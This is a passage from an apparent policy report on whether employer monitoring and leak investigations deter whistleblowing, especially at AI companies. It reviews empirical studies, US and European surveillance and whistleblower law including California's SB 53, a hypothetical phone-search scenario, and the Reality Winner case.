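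The average monitored worker in these studies was not terrified, which counts somewhat against the idea that monitoring creates a general climate of fear. But the employers were measuring work, not looking for leakers, and an average over all workers could hide a large effect on the few with something to report.

In *Stripped of Agency*, Thiel and colleagues (2023) found that monitoring can even encourage misconduct. They surveyed more than 100 US employees and found that those under monitoring were more likely to take unapproved breaks, ignore instructions, steal equipment and deliberately work slowly. Employers may monitor people they already distrust, so the researchers also ran an experiment. They gave about 200 other employees a set of tasks and an opportunity to cheat, and those told they were under electronic surveillance, half of the group, cheated more. The researchers suggest that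 monitored people feel less responsible for their conduct. The effect was weaker among people who felt their employer treated them fairly.

This result could mean either less whistleblowing or more. People who feel less responsible for what they do may also feel less responsible for stopping others, especially if they assume that the security team sees everything. But leaking usually breaks a rule, and resentful staff may be more willing to break it. *Human vs. Algorithmic Auditors* (2025) describes earlier research on the second possibility. In that research, electronic surveillance provoked "reactance", an urge to resist a restriction, and people who felt it were more likely to say they intended to do things that harmed their employer.

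Monitoring by AI seems to provoke more resistance than monitoring by people. In experiments by Schlund and Zitek (2024), participants believed that either an AI system or a person was monitoring them, and they criticized the AI system more. But the participants had no wrongdoing to report, and complaining to a researcher about a monitor is much easier than reporting a manager's fraud.

Companies also use AI to ask staff about their concerns. *AI-Mediated Employee Voice and Performance* (2026) notes that organisations are rapidly adopting these systems without causal evidence on whether they work as well as human listeners. No published experiment seems to have told some employees that a language model reads their messages and then measured their willingness to report wrongdoing. Such an experiment would be fairly cheap to run with invented scenarios, but it would measure only intentions.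 *Whistleblowing in Organizations* (Mesmer-Magnus and Viswesvaran, 2005), which combined 26 samples, found that the factors associated with intending to report differ from those associated with actually reporting.

### Changing what retaliation costs

There is better evidence that people report more when they have less to lose. In *The Effect of Retaliation Costs on Employee Whistleblowing*, Heese and Pérez-Cavazos (2021) used the fact that US states raise unemployment benefits at different times and by different amounts. Higher benefits reduce what employees lose if their employer fires them in retaliation. They found that when benefits rose, employees made more workplace safety complaints to the Occupational Safety and Health Administration, the federal safety regulator.

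This study measures actual reports to a regulator, and few employees who complain about a missing guard rail can influence the state's benefit rates. Something else, such as the job market, may still have changed in those states at the same time. The result also concerns *C*, not *q*. The decision model multiplies the two, so evidence that *C* matters makes it more likely that *q* matters too. But employees might respond to a benefit cheque they can count on and ignore a monitoring system they rarely think about.

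*Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?* (Dyck, Morse and Zingales, 2010) traced who had exposed 216 alleged frauds at large US companies between 1996 and 2004. Employees exposed about 17% of them, a larger share than auditors or the Securities and Exchange Commission. In 82% of the cases with a named employee, that person was dismissed, resigned under pressure or had their duties significantly changed. For a senior employee who loses their job, unemployment benefits replace only a small part of the loss.

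Money seems to have made a difference here too. Employees exposed 41% of the frauds in healthcare, where whistleblowers can often claim a share of what the government recovers, compared with 14% in other industries. A large reward can outweigh a high risk of being identified. But the sample contains only frauds that somebody exposed, so it cannot show how many employees knew about a fraud and decided that reporting it was too risky.

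### Fear of identification, fear of retaliation and futility

Monitoring matters most if people stay silent mainly because they expect to be identified. There is less evidence for this reason than for fear of retaliation or the belief that reporting changes nothing. The Project On Government Oversight's *Caught Between Conscience and Career* describes fears of reprisal and futility as the dominant reasons for silence in all sectors.

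Identification is hard to separate from retaliation because most people want anonymity to avoid being punished. In the 2010 federal survey, 80% said being able to report without disclosing their identity would be important. An inspector general told the Merit Systems Protection Board that anonymity often fails because the people accused can work out from circumstantial evidence who complained. This can happen without access logs or any other monitoring, for example if three people attended a meeting and one of them had objected.

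Another inspector general advised some employees to give up anonymity. If only a few people know about the wrongdoing, or the employee has already complained to management, signing a consent to be named makes it easier to prove later that managers knew who had made the report. So a higher *q* can sometimes lower *C*, if the law works and the employee can wait for it to do so.

Futility is the explanation for not reporting with the strongest support in the federal survey, where 54% were concerned that nothing would be done and 37% were concerned about suspension, demotion or dismissal. There is reason to discount this a little, because it is more comfortable to say in a survey that the agency would not have listened than to admit being afraid.

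The explanations also interact. In the earlier invented example, the new monitoring would raise the minimum chance of success the employee needs before reporting from 12% to 36%. Monitoring would therefore deter reporting most where staff already doubt that anyone will act, and much less where they have seen reports succeed. No study has tested this, but it would explain why a heavily monitored hospital with a trusted complaints office might still receive plenty of reports.

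### Reports that go elsewhere

People who fear monitoring at work may report elsewhere instead of staying silent. The journalists who spoke to Human Rights Watch had turned to encryption, disposable phones and in-person meetings. These methods took extra time, but they kept some sources talking.

AI companies show signs of a similar shift. AIWI's *Anonymous Sources* tracked 30 selected anonymous disclosures between March 2025 and February 2026, of which 16 concerned AI safety. That is more than all the named cases AIWI had documented in nearly a decade. In a related announcement, AIWI describes insiders raising concerns anonymously through journalists. Fear of leak hunts could have produced this pattern, but so could growing press interest in AI, a larger workforce or AIWI looking harder for anonymous cases.

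By contrast, *Insights for an AI Whistleblower Office from 30 Case Studies* (2026) found that only 13% of the whistleblowers it examined, about four people, had sought anonymity. Cases often become famous because somebody agreed to be named. Neither collection shows what share of all whistleblowers want to stay anonymous.

It is also possible that monitoring makes little difference to the total number of people who report. Between 1992 and 2010, email and computer records became normal in government offices, yet the share of federal employees who saw wrongdoing but did not report it fell from 40% to 35%. The share who went to the news media was below 1% in both years. This evidence is weak because whistleblower law and training also changed over that period, but a very large chilling effect from ordinary electronic records should have been visible.

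AIWI warns that raising concerns internally may increase the risk of retaliation, citing research by Kohn and others that found internal whistleblowers account for over 90% of corporate retaliation cases under federal law. The figure does not establish this by itself, because if 95% of whistleblowers first report internally, they would make up about 95% of retaliation cases even if internal and external reporting were equally dangerous. An employee who reads the statistic may still go straight to a journalist, and the employer would then lose the chance to fix the problem first.

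### Why unmade reports are hard to count

The number of reports an employer receives depends on how much wrongdoing there is, how many people notice it and how many of those speak up. If complaints fall by a third after a company installs monitoring, the software may have scared witnesses out of reporting or deterred the wrongdoing itself. Complaints could stay level even if both happened, provided more people noticed the wrongdoing that remained.

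Researchers can sometimes estimate how many cases stay hidden by finding an event that exposes them. In *How Pervasive Is Corporate Fraud?*, Dyck, Morse and Zingales (2023) used the 2002 collapse of the accounting firm Arthur Andersen, which forced its clients to hire new auditors who had good reason to examine the old accounts closely. By comparing these companies with others, the researchers estimated that only about a third of corporate frauds normally come to light. A similar study of monitoring would need an outside event that exposed wrongdoing at both monitored and unmonitored companies, and a count of the employees at each who knew about it but did not report it.

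People may hide concerns even when asked directly. Levin (2026), in *Positive Ratings, Hidden Concerns*, studied a consulting firm where staff filled in a short survey and then discussed the same themes with an AI voice agent. In 44 first interviews, between 20% and 41% of sessions contained a favourable rating followed by a substantial concern about the same theme, depending on what counted as favourable. Employees also softened and limited their criticism, particularly when they doubted that the process was legitimate, so the interviews may have missed other concerns.

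Surveys also miss people who decline to take part, and about 42% of the federal employees approached in 2010 did not reply. Most were probably busy, but a survey about retaliation is easy to distrust when a government body sends it to government staff. Employees who stay silent because they think their employer is watching have much the same reason to ignore a questionnaire that arrives on a work computer.

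## What the law lets employers monitor in the United States and Europe

Most monitoring by employers is legal in the United States. American law gives companies wide freedom to search their own systems and mostly steps in later, if a company punishes someone for a protected disclosure. European law also restricts the search itself, although an employer with a specific suspicion and careful paperwork can still monitor a great deal.

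### The consent and provider exceptions

The main federal statute is the Electronic Communications Privacy Act of 1986. One part covers the interception of messages in transit, and another, the Stored Communications Act, covers messages in storage. Intercepting other people's communications without a court's approval is a crime punishable by up to five years in prison and fines of up to $250,000, or $500,000 for an organisation, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Privacy*.

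Very little workplace monitoring leads to such penalties, partly because the ban does not apply if one party to the communication has consented. Employers usually get this consent through a policy that staff sign when they join or a notice on the login screen. Because the employee's consent is enough, the employer may also read messages from people who never agreed to monitoring, such as a regulator who emails the employee at work. Some states, including California, require everyone in a confidential conversation to consent before anyone records it.

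The U.S. Code (2023) also makes an exception for communication service providers, whose staff may intercept messages in the normal course of their work if this is necessary to run the service or protect the provider's rights or property. A company with its own email system can argue that it is the provider and that a leak threatens its property. Under the exception for stored messages, the provider can authorise access without giving a reason.

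A 2003 appeals court ruling, *Fraser v. Nationwide*, shows how this works in a leak search. Richard Fraser, an insurance agent, said that Nationwide had ended his contract because he complained about the company to Pennsylvania's attorney general. Nationwide said he had been disloyal. It had searched its server for his emails because it worried that he might be giving secrets to competitors. The court found that the search broke neither part of the act, since Nationwide had not intercepted anything in transit and ran the system that stored the emails. The result did not depend on which side was right about the dismissal.

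Employers are largely not free to monitor accounts that someone else runs. *Workplace Surveillance and Insider Threat Risk Management* (Gelman, Hastings and colleagues, 2026) describes a New York case between two fitness companies, one of which had read a former employee's personal email without authorisation. The court found that this violated the Stored Communications Act and barred the company from using the emails in the lawsuit. The limit is much less clear when an employee uses one account for both work and private life, as Amar Bhakta alleges happens under Apple's iCloud arrangement.

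### Spying on staff who act together

The National Labor Relations Act of 1935 is one of the few American laws that restrict surveillance itself. It protects employees who act together over pay and working conditions. An employer can break the law by spying on this activity, or by giving staff the impression that it is doing so, even if it punishes no one. This rule was the basis for the surveillance claims against Apple that the labour board's prosecutors later withdrew.

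The act would help only some AI researchers. It excludes supervisors and generally protects only activity connected to the employees' own working conditions. Researchers who jointly complain that managers punish people for raising safety concerns have a reasonable claim to protection. Those who object only that a model could endanger the public have a much weaker claim, even though the public has more at stake.

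The board's position also depends heavily on who runs it. Since 2019 it has generally let employers restrict work email to business, which makes it easier for them to justify looking at what staff send. In an October 2022 memo, its general counsel, Jennifer Abruzzo, proposed treating monitoring as presumptively unlawful if, taken as a whole, it would tend to discourage a reasonable employee from protected activity. That test would have come close to addressing the chilling effect directly. Her acting successor withdrew the memo in February 2025.

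The board can order an employer that loses a case to stop the violation, post a notice and reinstate dismissed staff with back pay, but the act does not provide for fines.

### Laws that require notice

Some US states require employers to tell staff about monitoring. Gelman and colleagues list New York, Connecticut and Delaware. Maine passed a broader law in 2026 that requires employers to explain what kind of monitoring they do and why, and to mention it in job interviews. It also lets employees refuse access to their personal accounts for surveillance.

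In New York, an employer who fails to give notice of monitoring faces a civil penalty of $500 for the first offence and $3,000 for the third and later ones. Connecticut lets an employer skip the notice if it reasonably believes that employees are breaking the law or violating the employer's legal rights, and that monitoring may produce evidence. A leak investigation could easily meet those conditions.

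California's consumer privacy act now requires larger companies to tell staff in the state what kinds of personal data they collect and why. Gelman and colleagues write that the act does not require employers to notify staff, but that was broadly true of its full protections only until the main exemption for employee data expired at the start of 2023.

Employers that must give notice can still monitor staff, but not in secret. The notice may deter whistleblowers, but those who know about the monitoring can at least use another device.

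### The securities regulator's rule against impeding reports

Rule 21F-17 of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), in force since 2011, forbids anyone to "take any action to impede" a person from telling SEC staff about a possible securities violation. The rule names confidentiality agreements as an example. It applies to private companies as well as public ones, so it can cover an AI developer that has not yet gone public.

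The SEC brought its first case under the rule in 2015, against KBR, an engineering company. KBR had made witnesses in internal investigations sign a statement that they could face discipline if they discussed an interview without permission from its lawyers. The SEC knew of nobody the statement had stopped from coming forward, but KBR still agreed to pay $130,000 and change the wording. A leak investigator who tells a researcher not to discuss an interview with anyone would take a similar risk.

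How far the rule covers technical measures is less certain. In 2022 the SEC fined David Hansen, a co-founder of the software company NS8, about $97,500. An employee had raised concerns about inflated customer data, and Hansen had then helped cut off the employee's access to company systems. Commissioner Hester Peirce objected that the SEC had not explained how this hindered the employee from contacting it. Her objection has some force, because the employee could still call the SEC, though perhaps with little evidence to offer. Reading an employee's mail would be even harder to bring under the rule, because it doesn't stop the employee from writing to the SEC.

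The rule also covers only securities violations. Someone who wants to report a dangerous model would need to argue that the company had misled investors about it.

Another federal law, the Defend Trade Secrets Act, has since 2016 protected anyone who discloses a trade secret in confidence to a government official or a lawyer solely to report or investigate a suspected violation of law. It does not cover disclosures to journalists, and it would not help someone reporting a danger that is still legal.

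### California's SB 53

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, was written to address this last gap. It applies to frontier developers, which it defines as those using more than 10²⁶ computing operations to train a model. Its whistleblower provisions, reproduced in Counsel Stack's *California § 1107.1*, bar a developer from retaliating against a "covered employee" who discloses that its work puts the public in specific and substantial danger through a catastrophic risk. They also bar any rule or contract that prevents such a disclosure. The employee needs reasonable cause to believe the information, and can take it to the state's attorney general, a federal authority, a manager, or another covered employee with power to investigate.

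California's SB 53 protects only "covered employees", who are responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. LawAI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* notes that this could mean only a few members of a safety team or everyone who works on information security, and that a court may have to decide. The law does not protect contractors, although AI companies often hire them to test models. Lawmakers removed contractors from the bill, according to a California Assembly analysis.

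A catastrophic risk must threaten to kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. It must also involve a model that does one of the following:

- gives expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- carries out a cyberattack or a serious crime without meaningful human oversight;
- escapes the control of its developer or user.

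LawAI notes that crimes a person directs a model to commit are outside this definition, whatever their scale. In a covert power grab, for example, an AI company's leaders might secretly tell a model to break into government systems. The model would be obeying them, so a report about the plan would probably not count as a report of catastrophic risk. The plan would still be illegal, though, and California's general whistleblower law protects any employee who reports a suspected violation of law to a government agency. Someone has the least protection if they notice preparations that look alarming but don't yet seem to break any law.

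SB 53 also forbids large developers, those with annual revenue above $500 million, from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, and requires them to publish a safety framework and follow it. Breaking these rules is illegal, so any employee can report a violation with protection, including staff who would not count as covered employees.

SB 53 also requires large developers to provide an anonymous internal reporting channel. The whistleblower gets monthly updates, and directors and officers see the reports every quarter, except any who are accused in them. But LawAI found that the law does not explicitly bar a company from trying to identify who used the channel, so a search like the one Jes Staley ordered at Barclays would not clearly break it until the company acted against the person it identified. Letting only covered employees use the channel would also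 narrow the list of people who could have written a report.

In court, the rules favour the employee. An employee who shows that their report contributed to their dismissal wins unless the developer proves, by "clear and convincing evidence", that it would have dismissed them anyway. A judge can temporarily halt the retaliation, and must consider its chilling effect on colleagues when deciding whether to. An employee who wins can recover legal fees as well as damages.

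The state can fine a company up to $10,000 per violation for retaliation, compared with up to $1 million for other breaches of SB 53. A company with $500 million in annual revenue takes in $10,000 about every ten and a half minutes. A lawsuit by the employee is a much bigger threat, but the employee must be willing to sue.

The law would also do little for someone who wants to warn the public. *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) reports that in 2024 Daniel Kokotajlo, an OpenAI researcher, risked nearly $2 million in shares by refusing to sign an agreement never to criticise the company. SB 53 bars contracts that stop covered employees from going to the attorney general, but it does not explicitly protect public disclosure, even in an emergency. LawAI also doubts that the term "federal authority" clearly includes members of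 Congress.

### New York, Illinois and the federal bill

Staff in New York and Illinois can rely on whistleblower laws that apply in every industry. New York's protects reports to a supervisor or public body about a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety, even if nothing illegal has happened. As LawAI notes, harm to a single person can be enough, whereas SB 53's wording suggests that a risk of 49 deaths is not. New York's law also covers contractors. Employees must usually make a good-faith effort to tell the employer before going to a public body, unless they reasonably believe that a supervisor would destroy evidence or conceal the problem.

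Since January 2025, Illinois's amended Whistleblower Act has protected reports of similar dangers. So a researcher in Chicago or New York may have broader protection for an early warning than a colleague in San Francisco, where more of the leading AI companies are based.

No federal statute gives private-sector AI staff comparable protection. Sayidali and colleagues use OpenAI's Hugging Face breach as an example. It is unclear whether federal law would have protected an employee who foresaw the breach and warned a government body, because most private-sector protections cover only particular kinds of wrongdoing.

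The AI Whistleblower Protection Act would fill much of this gap. Senator Chuck Grassley, who had questioned the FBI about its insider-threat training, introduced it with five senators from both parties on 15 May 2025 (U.S. Senate, *AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, 2025). It would protect disclosures about AI security vulnerabilities, violations of law, and substantial and specific dangers to public safety, public health or national security. Leopold Aschenbrenner's memo about spies stealing OpenAI's secrets might well have qualified. According to Legisletter's *S. 1792*, an employee could take a warning to Congress, the Justice Department or their boss, and a successful claim could bring reinstatement and double back pay.

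The bill has moved slowly despite wide support. *Support Grows for AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, from Senator Chuck Grassley's office, reports that 22 groups wrote to the chairman of the committee responsible for the bill. Legisletter's record, updated in June 2026, shows no action since the bill was introduced and referred to that committee on the same day. Also in June, Grassley and Senator Chris Coons offered nearly identical text as an amendment to the annual defence bill, which Congress almost always passes. Their amendment also covers contractors. Sayidali and colleagues wrote in August that the amendment gave the proposal its best chance of a vote. They also pointed to a separate bipartisan draft, the Great American AI Act, which includes whistleblower protections.

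Grassley's bill would stop employers from forcing retaliation claims into private arbitration. But like SB 53, it only addresses retaliation, so an employer could still search its own systems for the person who made the report.

### Necessity and proportionality in Europe

European employers must justify monitoring before they start it, usually by citing their "legitimate interests" under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR). An employer must identify a real interest, such as protecting trade secrets, and show that the monitoring is necessary for it, and the employee's rights must not outweigh that interest. The employer must also tell staff what it collects, keep no more data than it needs, and avoid reusing the data for a purpose incompatible with the original one.

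Consent is much less useful to employers in Europe than in the United States. European regulators believe employees can rarely give it freely, because they depend on the employer for their income. A signature on a policy shows that the employee knew about the monitoring, but does not make it lawful.

The leading human rights case is *Bărbulescu v. Romania*. Bogdan Bărbulescu, a sales engineer, had set up a Yahoo Messenger account at his employer's request to answer customers. In July 2007 the company recorded his messages for just over a week, then confronted him with a 45-page transcript that included intimate exchanges with his fiancée. It dismissed him for breaking a ban on personal use. In September 2017 the Grand Chamber of the European Court of Human Rights ruled by 11 votes to 6 that Romania's courts had failed to protect his privacy. It held that an employer's instructions "cannot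 reduce private social life in the workplace to zero".

The ruling told national courts to ask:

1. whether the employer gave clear notice of the monitoring beforehand;
2. how far it went, including whether the employer read the content of messages or only recorded who was writing to whom;
3. whether the employer had legitimate reasons, which must be weightier for reading content;
4. whether a less intrusive method would have worked;
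5. what happened to the employee as a result;
6. whether there were adequate safeguards.

An employer investigating a leak is in a stronger position on these questions if it checks who opened the leaked file before reading anyone's messages. An employer that used a language model to read all staff messages after each unwelcome article would have trouble with the second and fourth questions.

Employers do not always have to give notice, however. In *López Ribalda v. Spain* (2019), the same court accepted hidden cameras in a supermarket that had been losing stock for months. The cameras covered the checkouts and ran for ten days, and the manager had a reasonable suspicion of serious theft. The court said the slightest suspicion would not be enough. A company that has lost important secrets could use this ruling to defend a short, narrow, covert search, whether the leaker was selling the secrets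 or exposing a fraud.

Bărbulescu, who had lost his job ten years earlier, received only his legal costs of €1,365 because the court considered its finding in his favour sufficient compensation for his distress.

Since February 2025, the EU's AI Act has also banned employers from using AI to infer employees' emotions from biometric data, such as a face or voice, except for medical or safety reasons. The ban does not cover software that detects anger from the wording of a message, which is closer to how insider-threat tools look for disgruntled staff.

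### The fine on Amazon's warehouses

France's dispute with Amazon shows how much monitoring can pass these tests. The data-protection regulator, CNIL, inspected Amazon's French warehouse business in November 2019 and fined it €32 million in December 2023. Workers handled packages with handheld scanners that also produced data on their pace and pauses. Reuters' *Amazon appeals $34.6 million fine by French regulator over staff monitoring* (2024) reported that CNIL called the system "excessively intrusive".

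On 23 December 2025 France's highest administrative court, the Conseil d'État, cut Amazon's fine to €15 million, according to ACA-Europe's *Flash 1 2026* (2026). The court found three of the disputed measures lawful. According to PPC Land's *France slashes Amazon's GDPR fine from €32M to €15M over warehouse monitoring*, one flagged items scanned less than 1.25 seconds apart, another recorded when a scanner was idle for more than ten minutes, and the third covered activity just before and after breaks. The court reasoned that the first helped catch stocking errors and that the other two were limited enough to be proportionate.

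It upheld the finding that Amazon had kept all the indicators for 31 days without showing that it needed each of them for so long. Amazon did not contest some smaller violations, including failing to inform temporary workers properly and securing its video system poorly.

The case was about productivity, but the part on storage could matter to whistleblowers. If an employer deletes records after a month, it cannot use them to find out who opened a document six weeks before an article appeared. But employers can justify keeping security logs longer than productivity figures, because a break-in may go unnoticed for months. CNIL generally recommends keeping such logs for six months to a year.

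More than six years passed between the inspection and the ruling. Regulators also have to find out about the monitoring before they can act. In Germany, managers at the clothing chain H&M kept notes on employees' health and family problems, which came to light only when an error made the files visible across the company. H&M was fined €35.3 million. A leader's secret search for a whistleblower would leave fewer traces than monitoring warehouse workers through their scanners.

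### Works councils in Germany

German employees can elect a works council, a body that represents them inside the company. Under the Works Constitution Act, the employer needs the council's agreement to introduce or use technology designed to monitor staff behaviour or performance. The Federal Labour Court interprets "designed" to cover any system that can be used this way, which includes most modern office software. If the two sides can't agree, a conciliation committee with a neutral chair decides.

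A council can insist on rules that directly affect whistleblowers. For example, before agreeing to software that records file access, it might require that a council member be present whenever anyone looks up a named person. This is the closest either system comes to outside approval before a search. A chief executive who wants to introduce a tool like OpenAI's reported leak-hunting chatbot also has to explain it to council members the executive did not choose.

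But many workplaces have no works council, and works councils do not represent senior executives. A manager might also ignore the agreement and hope nobody notices. German courts have sometimes let employers use evidence obtained in breach of such rules.

German courts can refuse to consider evidence that an employer gathered by monitoring an employee without a concrete suspicion of wrongdoing. In July 2017 the Federal Labour Court considered the dismissal of a web developer whose employer had recorded everything he typed. The records suggested that he had done private work in office hours, and he admitted some of it. The court refused to consider the records because the employer had no concrete suspicion of a crime or serious breach of duty when it began recording, and it ruled the dismissal invalid.

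### The Whistleblower Directive and *Halet*

The EU's Whistleblower Directive of 2019 protects people who report breaches of EU law in listed areas. It covers employees, contractors, shareholders, job applicants and former staff, along with colleagues and relatives who might suffer for the report. Companies with 50 or more workers must have an internal reporting channel, but staff may go straight to a public authority. They are also protected if they go public because the authority failed to act in time or because the public is in imminent danger.

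The directive also requires confidentiality. Without the whistleblower's explicit consent, nobody beyond the authorised staff who handle reports may learn the whistleblower's identity, or any information from which it could be deduced, unless the law requires disclosure for an official investigation or court case. EU countries must penalise people who breach this duty or hinder a report.

This goes further than SB 53, because a whistleblowing officer who gave the security team a whistleblower's name would break the law even if the whistleblower suffered no harm. But the directive does not expressly forbid a chief executive from trying to identify the whistleblower without the officer's help. A court might treat such a search as hindering reports, but the duty of confidentiality mainly covers passing on a name, and investigators who worked it out from access logs could argue that nobody passed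 it on.

Under the directive, once a whistleblower shows that they made a protected report and then suffered harm, courts presume retaliation and the employer must prove otherwise. In California, the employee must first show that the report probably contributed to the dismissal. If a judge thinks it equally likely that the report did or did not contribute, the employee loses at that stage in California but wins under the directive.

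The difference matters because the reasons for a dismissal are often disputed. Sayidali and colleagues describe a safety executive whom OpenAI dismissed in January 2026, within weeks of her objecting to a product launch and raising child-safety concerns. The company said it dismissed her for sexual discrimination against a male employee, which she denies, and that her concerns played no part. Outsiders cannot tell who is right, so the outcome of such a dispute could depend on which side has the burden of proof.

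Since 2 August 2026 the directive has also covered breaches of the AI Act. The act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce serious risks, report serious incidents and protect the models from theft. An employee who learns that a company has hidden a serious incident can report it to the European Commission's AI Office with the directive's protection. That protection will help staff in Paris or Dublin more than those in San Francisco, because an American employee would probably struggle to enforce it against an American employer.

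The right to free expression can separately protect disclosures to the press. Raphaël Halet worked for the accounting firm PwC in Luxembourg and gave a journalist 16 documents about multinational companies' taxes. An internal PwC investigation identified him, and he lost his job. Luxembourg's courts convicted him and fined him €1,000. In February 2023, in *Halet v. Luxembourg*, the European Court of Human Rights ruled by 12 votes to 5 that the conviction had violated his rights. It awarded him €15,000 in damages plus costs.

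The court weighed whether Halet had other channels, whether the documents were genuine, and whether he acted in good faith. It then compared the public interest with the harm to PwC and considered how severe his punishment was. The tax arrangements were legal, but the court held that information can deserve protection if it contributes to an important public debate. This helps AI researchers, whose concerns may also be about lawful conduct. Martin Tripp's case in Nevada depended mainly on whether Tesla had permitted him to share its data, which would have been only one part of this analysis.

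*Halet* was about the whistleblower's punishment, and the court was not asked to rule on PwC's investigation. A whistleblower who wins on similar grounds will already have been identified.

### An employer asks to see a personal phone

Suppose an AI company looking for the source of a press article asks a researcher to unlock her personal phone, as OpenAI's security team reportedly asked three of its staff to do in 2026. She had nothing to do with the article, but a month earlier she had used that phone to write to the authorities about a falsified safety test.

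For an employee in San Francisco, the most relevant law is California's Labor Code section 980. It bars employers from requiring or requesting employees' passwords for "personal social media", or asking employees to open it in the employer's presence. The law defines the term very broadly, including text messages, email and photographs. But an employer may still ask an employee to divulge such content if it reasonably believes the content is relevant to an investigation of misconduct, and may use the content only for that investigation or a related proceeding.

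The exception mentions divulging content but not handing over passwords or opening accounts while someone watches. The researcher's lawyer could therefore argue that the company may ask for particular messages but not for an unlocked phone. The company would reply that looking at the messages together is one way for her to divulge them. There is little case law to settle this, and she has to decide in the meeting.

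Unlocking the phone could count as consent under the federal laws, but consent given under pressure can be challenged. In a New Jersey case, a restaurant manager got a hostess's password to a private online group where staff criticised the management. She testified that she feared trouble if she refused. In 2009 a jury found that the company had violated the Stored Communications Act. But that law may not protect messages stored only on the phone, because a federal appeals court ruled in 2012 that it does not cover data in a phone's own memory.

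The researcher can lose her job for refusing. Most private employment in California is at will, which means the employer can end it for any reason the law does not forbid. Section 980 protects her from punishment for refusing only if the request is unlawful. If the request fits the exception, the company can treat her refusal as failure to cooperate. If it doesn't, she may have a claim, but the state's Labor Commissioner has no duty to investigate it, and she could spend years in court proving that she was entitled to keep her phone locked.

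New York and Illinois have their own laws on employers' access to personal accounts. According to Gelman and colleagues, the Illinois act also forbids retaliation against someone who refuses a request for access.

If she unlocks the phone and the investigators see her message to the attorney general, the search has accidentally exposed a lawful whistleblower. SB 53 or the general whistleblower law would then forbid the company from punishing her for sending it. Neither law requires the investigators to disregard the message or keep it from the executives she accused, although section 980 gives her an argument against any use of it outside the leak investigation.

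In Munich, the company could not rely on her agreement alone, because a regulator or court would doubt that she gave it freely. It would need concrete grounds to suspect her in particular, and would have to show that less intrusive steps, such as checking its own access logs, were not enough. If many people had seen the leaked information, asking to inspect all their private phones would almost certainly be disproportionate. Even with good grounds to suspect her, the company should look for specific messages and not read the rest.

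Refusing would also be safer in Germany. At all but the smallest companies, an employer needs a legally recognised reason to dismiss an employee with more than six months' service, and refusing to open a private phone would rarely be one. An employer can still dismiss someone on strong suspicion of serious misconduct, after trying to establish the facts and hearing the employee's side, so she could lose her job despite refusing if the company's own logs pointed strongly to her. If there is a works council, the employer must consult it before any dismissal, or the dismissal is void.

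Her report would probably fall under the directive if the falsified test broke the AI Act. If the company dismissed her after seeing the message, it would have to prove that the report was not the reason.

### Limits on the search and on what follows

American law hardly limits an employer's searches of its own systems. The company needs neither a reason nor outside approval. The law does limit searches of personal accounts, spying on joint action by staff, and some secret recording. The other protections, including SB 53 and the pending federal bill, apply only after the employer has blocked a report or punished someone.

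European law limits the search itself, sometimes severely, but an employer can often ignore the limits without consequence until someone complains. The employee must first learn of the search, and a regulator or court may then take years to decide the case. Works councils are the main exception, because they can object before the employer starts using a tool.

The difference matters most to someone who has not yet reported anything. In California, her employer is allowed to look for her but not to punish her if it finds her. That is reassuring only if she trusts the courts to recognize the real reason for a dismissal. In the decision model, American law is mainly meant to lower *C*, the harm from being identified. European law is also meant to lower *q*, the chance of being identified, but it does so only to the extent that employers obey it when nobody is checking.

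## Reporting channels and what an employer can still see

An employee who doubts that the law will restrain her employer can still choose whom to tell, and her choice affects who learns her name and how secure her message is. It cannot change the records her employer's systems already made when she searched for, opened or printed the evidence.

### Who learns the whistleblower's name

| Route | Who usually learns the name | What the employer may still see |
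|---|---|---|
| Company hotline | Compliance or legal staff, or nobody if the report is anonymous | The full text of the report, and any visit to the hotline's website from a work device |
| Board member | The director, and anyone the director consults | Emails and calendar entries on company systems |
| Regulator | The officials on the case, or nobody if the regulator accepts anonymous reports | Questions and document requests that hint at what someone reported |
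| Lawyer or support organisation | The lawyer or adviser, usually under a duty of confidentiality | Messages and calls from work devices |
| Journalist | The journalist and perhaps an editor, or nobody | The published article, and any document the journalist shows the company for comment |

Outside firms run many company hotlines and can withhold a caller's name. They still pass on what the caller said, and a manager who knows the team may recognise who said it. California's SB 53 requires large AI developers to offer an anonymous internal channel, but the content of a report could still identify the employee who sent it. *Call on AI Companies Publish Your Whistleblowing Policies* argues that publishing these policies would let employees compare their protections. It could also let employees check who would read a report before they decide to send one.

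A director may be able to overrule a chief executive, but may also pass the complaint to the person it concerns. Leopold Aschenbrenner says OpenAI's HR department gave him a formal warning after he sent board members a memo about security. At HP, investigators obtained directors' phone records, which could have shown an employee's confidential call to a director.

A lawyer can approach a regulator without naming the client. The SEC accepts anonymous tips, but a whistleblower who wants to claim a reward anonymously must go through a lawyer. Legal privilege generally keeps conversations with a lawyer out of court, but this protection is weaker if the client wrote from a work account that the employer may read.

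The routes also differ in how soon the employer starts looking for the source. When a news article appears, the company learns immediately that someone talked and which facts they knew. A regulator may work for months before the company hears of it, and until then the company has no particular reason to check who opened the file.

### The Reality Winner case

In May 2017 Reality Winner, a contractor for the US National Security Agency (NSA), anonymously mailed the news site The Intercept a top-secret report on Russian military intelligence's attempts to hack into US voting systems. In The Intercept's *First Look to Support Defense of Reality Winner in Espionage Act Prosecution* (2017), the editor-in-chief wrote that the site did not know who its source was, so its journalists could not have named her even under a court order.

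The NSA identified Winner from its records within days. According to a search-warrant affidavit quoted in emptywheel's *Maddow's Forgery and Mistaken Timing*, she searched the classified system on 9 May and printed the report, which had come out four days earlier. She printed no other intelligence report that month.

On 30 May The Intercept gave the NSA a copy of the report to check that it was genuine. According to the arrest affidavit by FBI agent Garrick, creases in the pages suggested that someone had printed the report and carried it out by hand. Of the six people who had printed it, only Winner had emailed the outlet from her desk computer. FBI agents questioned her at home on 3 June, and she admitted leaking the report. The Intercept published its story two days later.

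Winner's emails had nothing to do with the leak. In one she asked for a podcast transcript, and another confirmed a subscription, according to Raw Story's *'Intercept’ leaker arrest resulted from a search warrant for podcast transcripts*. Plenty of people at a large agency may have sent such emails, so they were strong evidence only because the print log had narrowed the search to six people.

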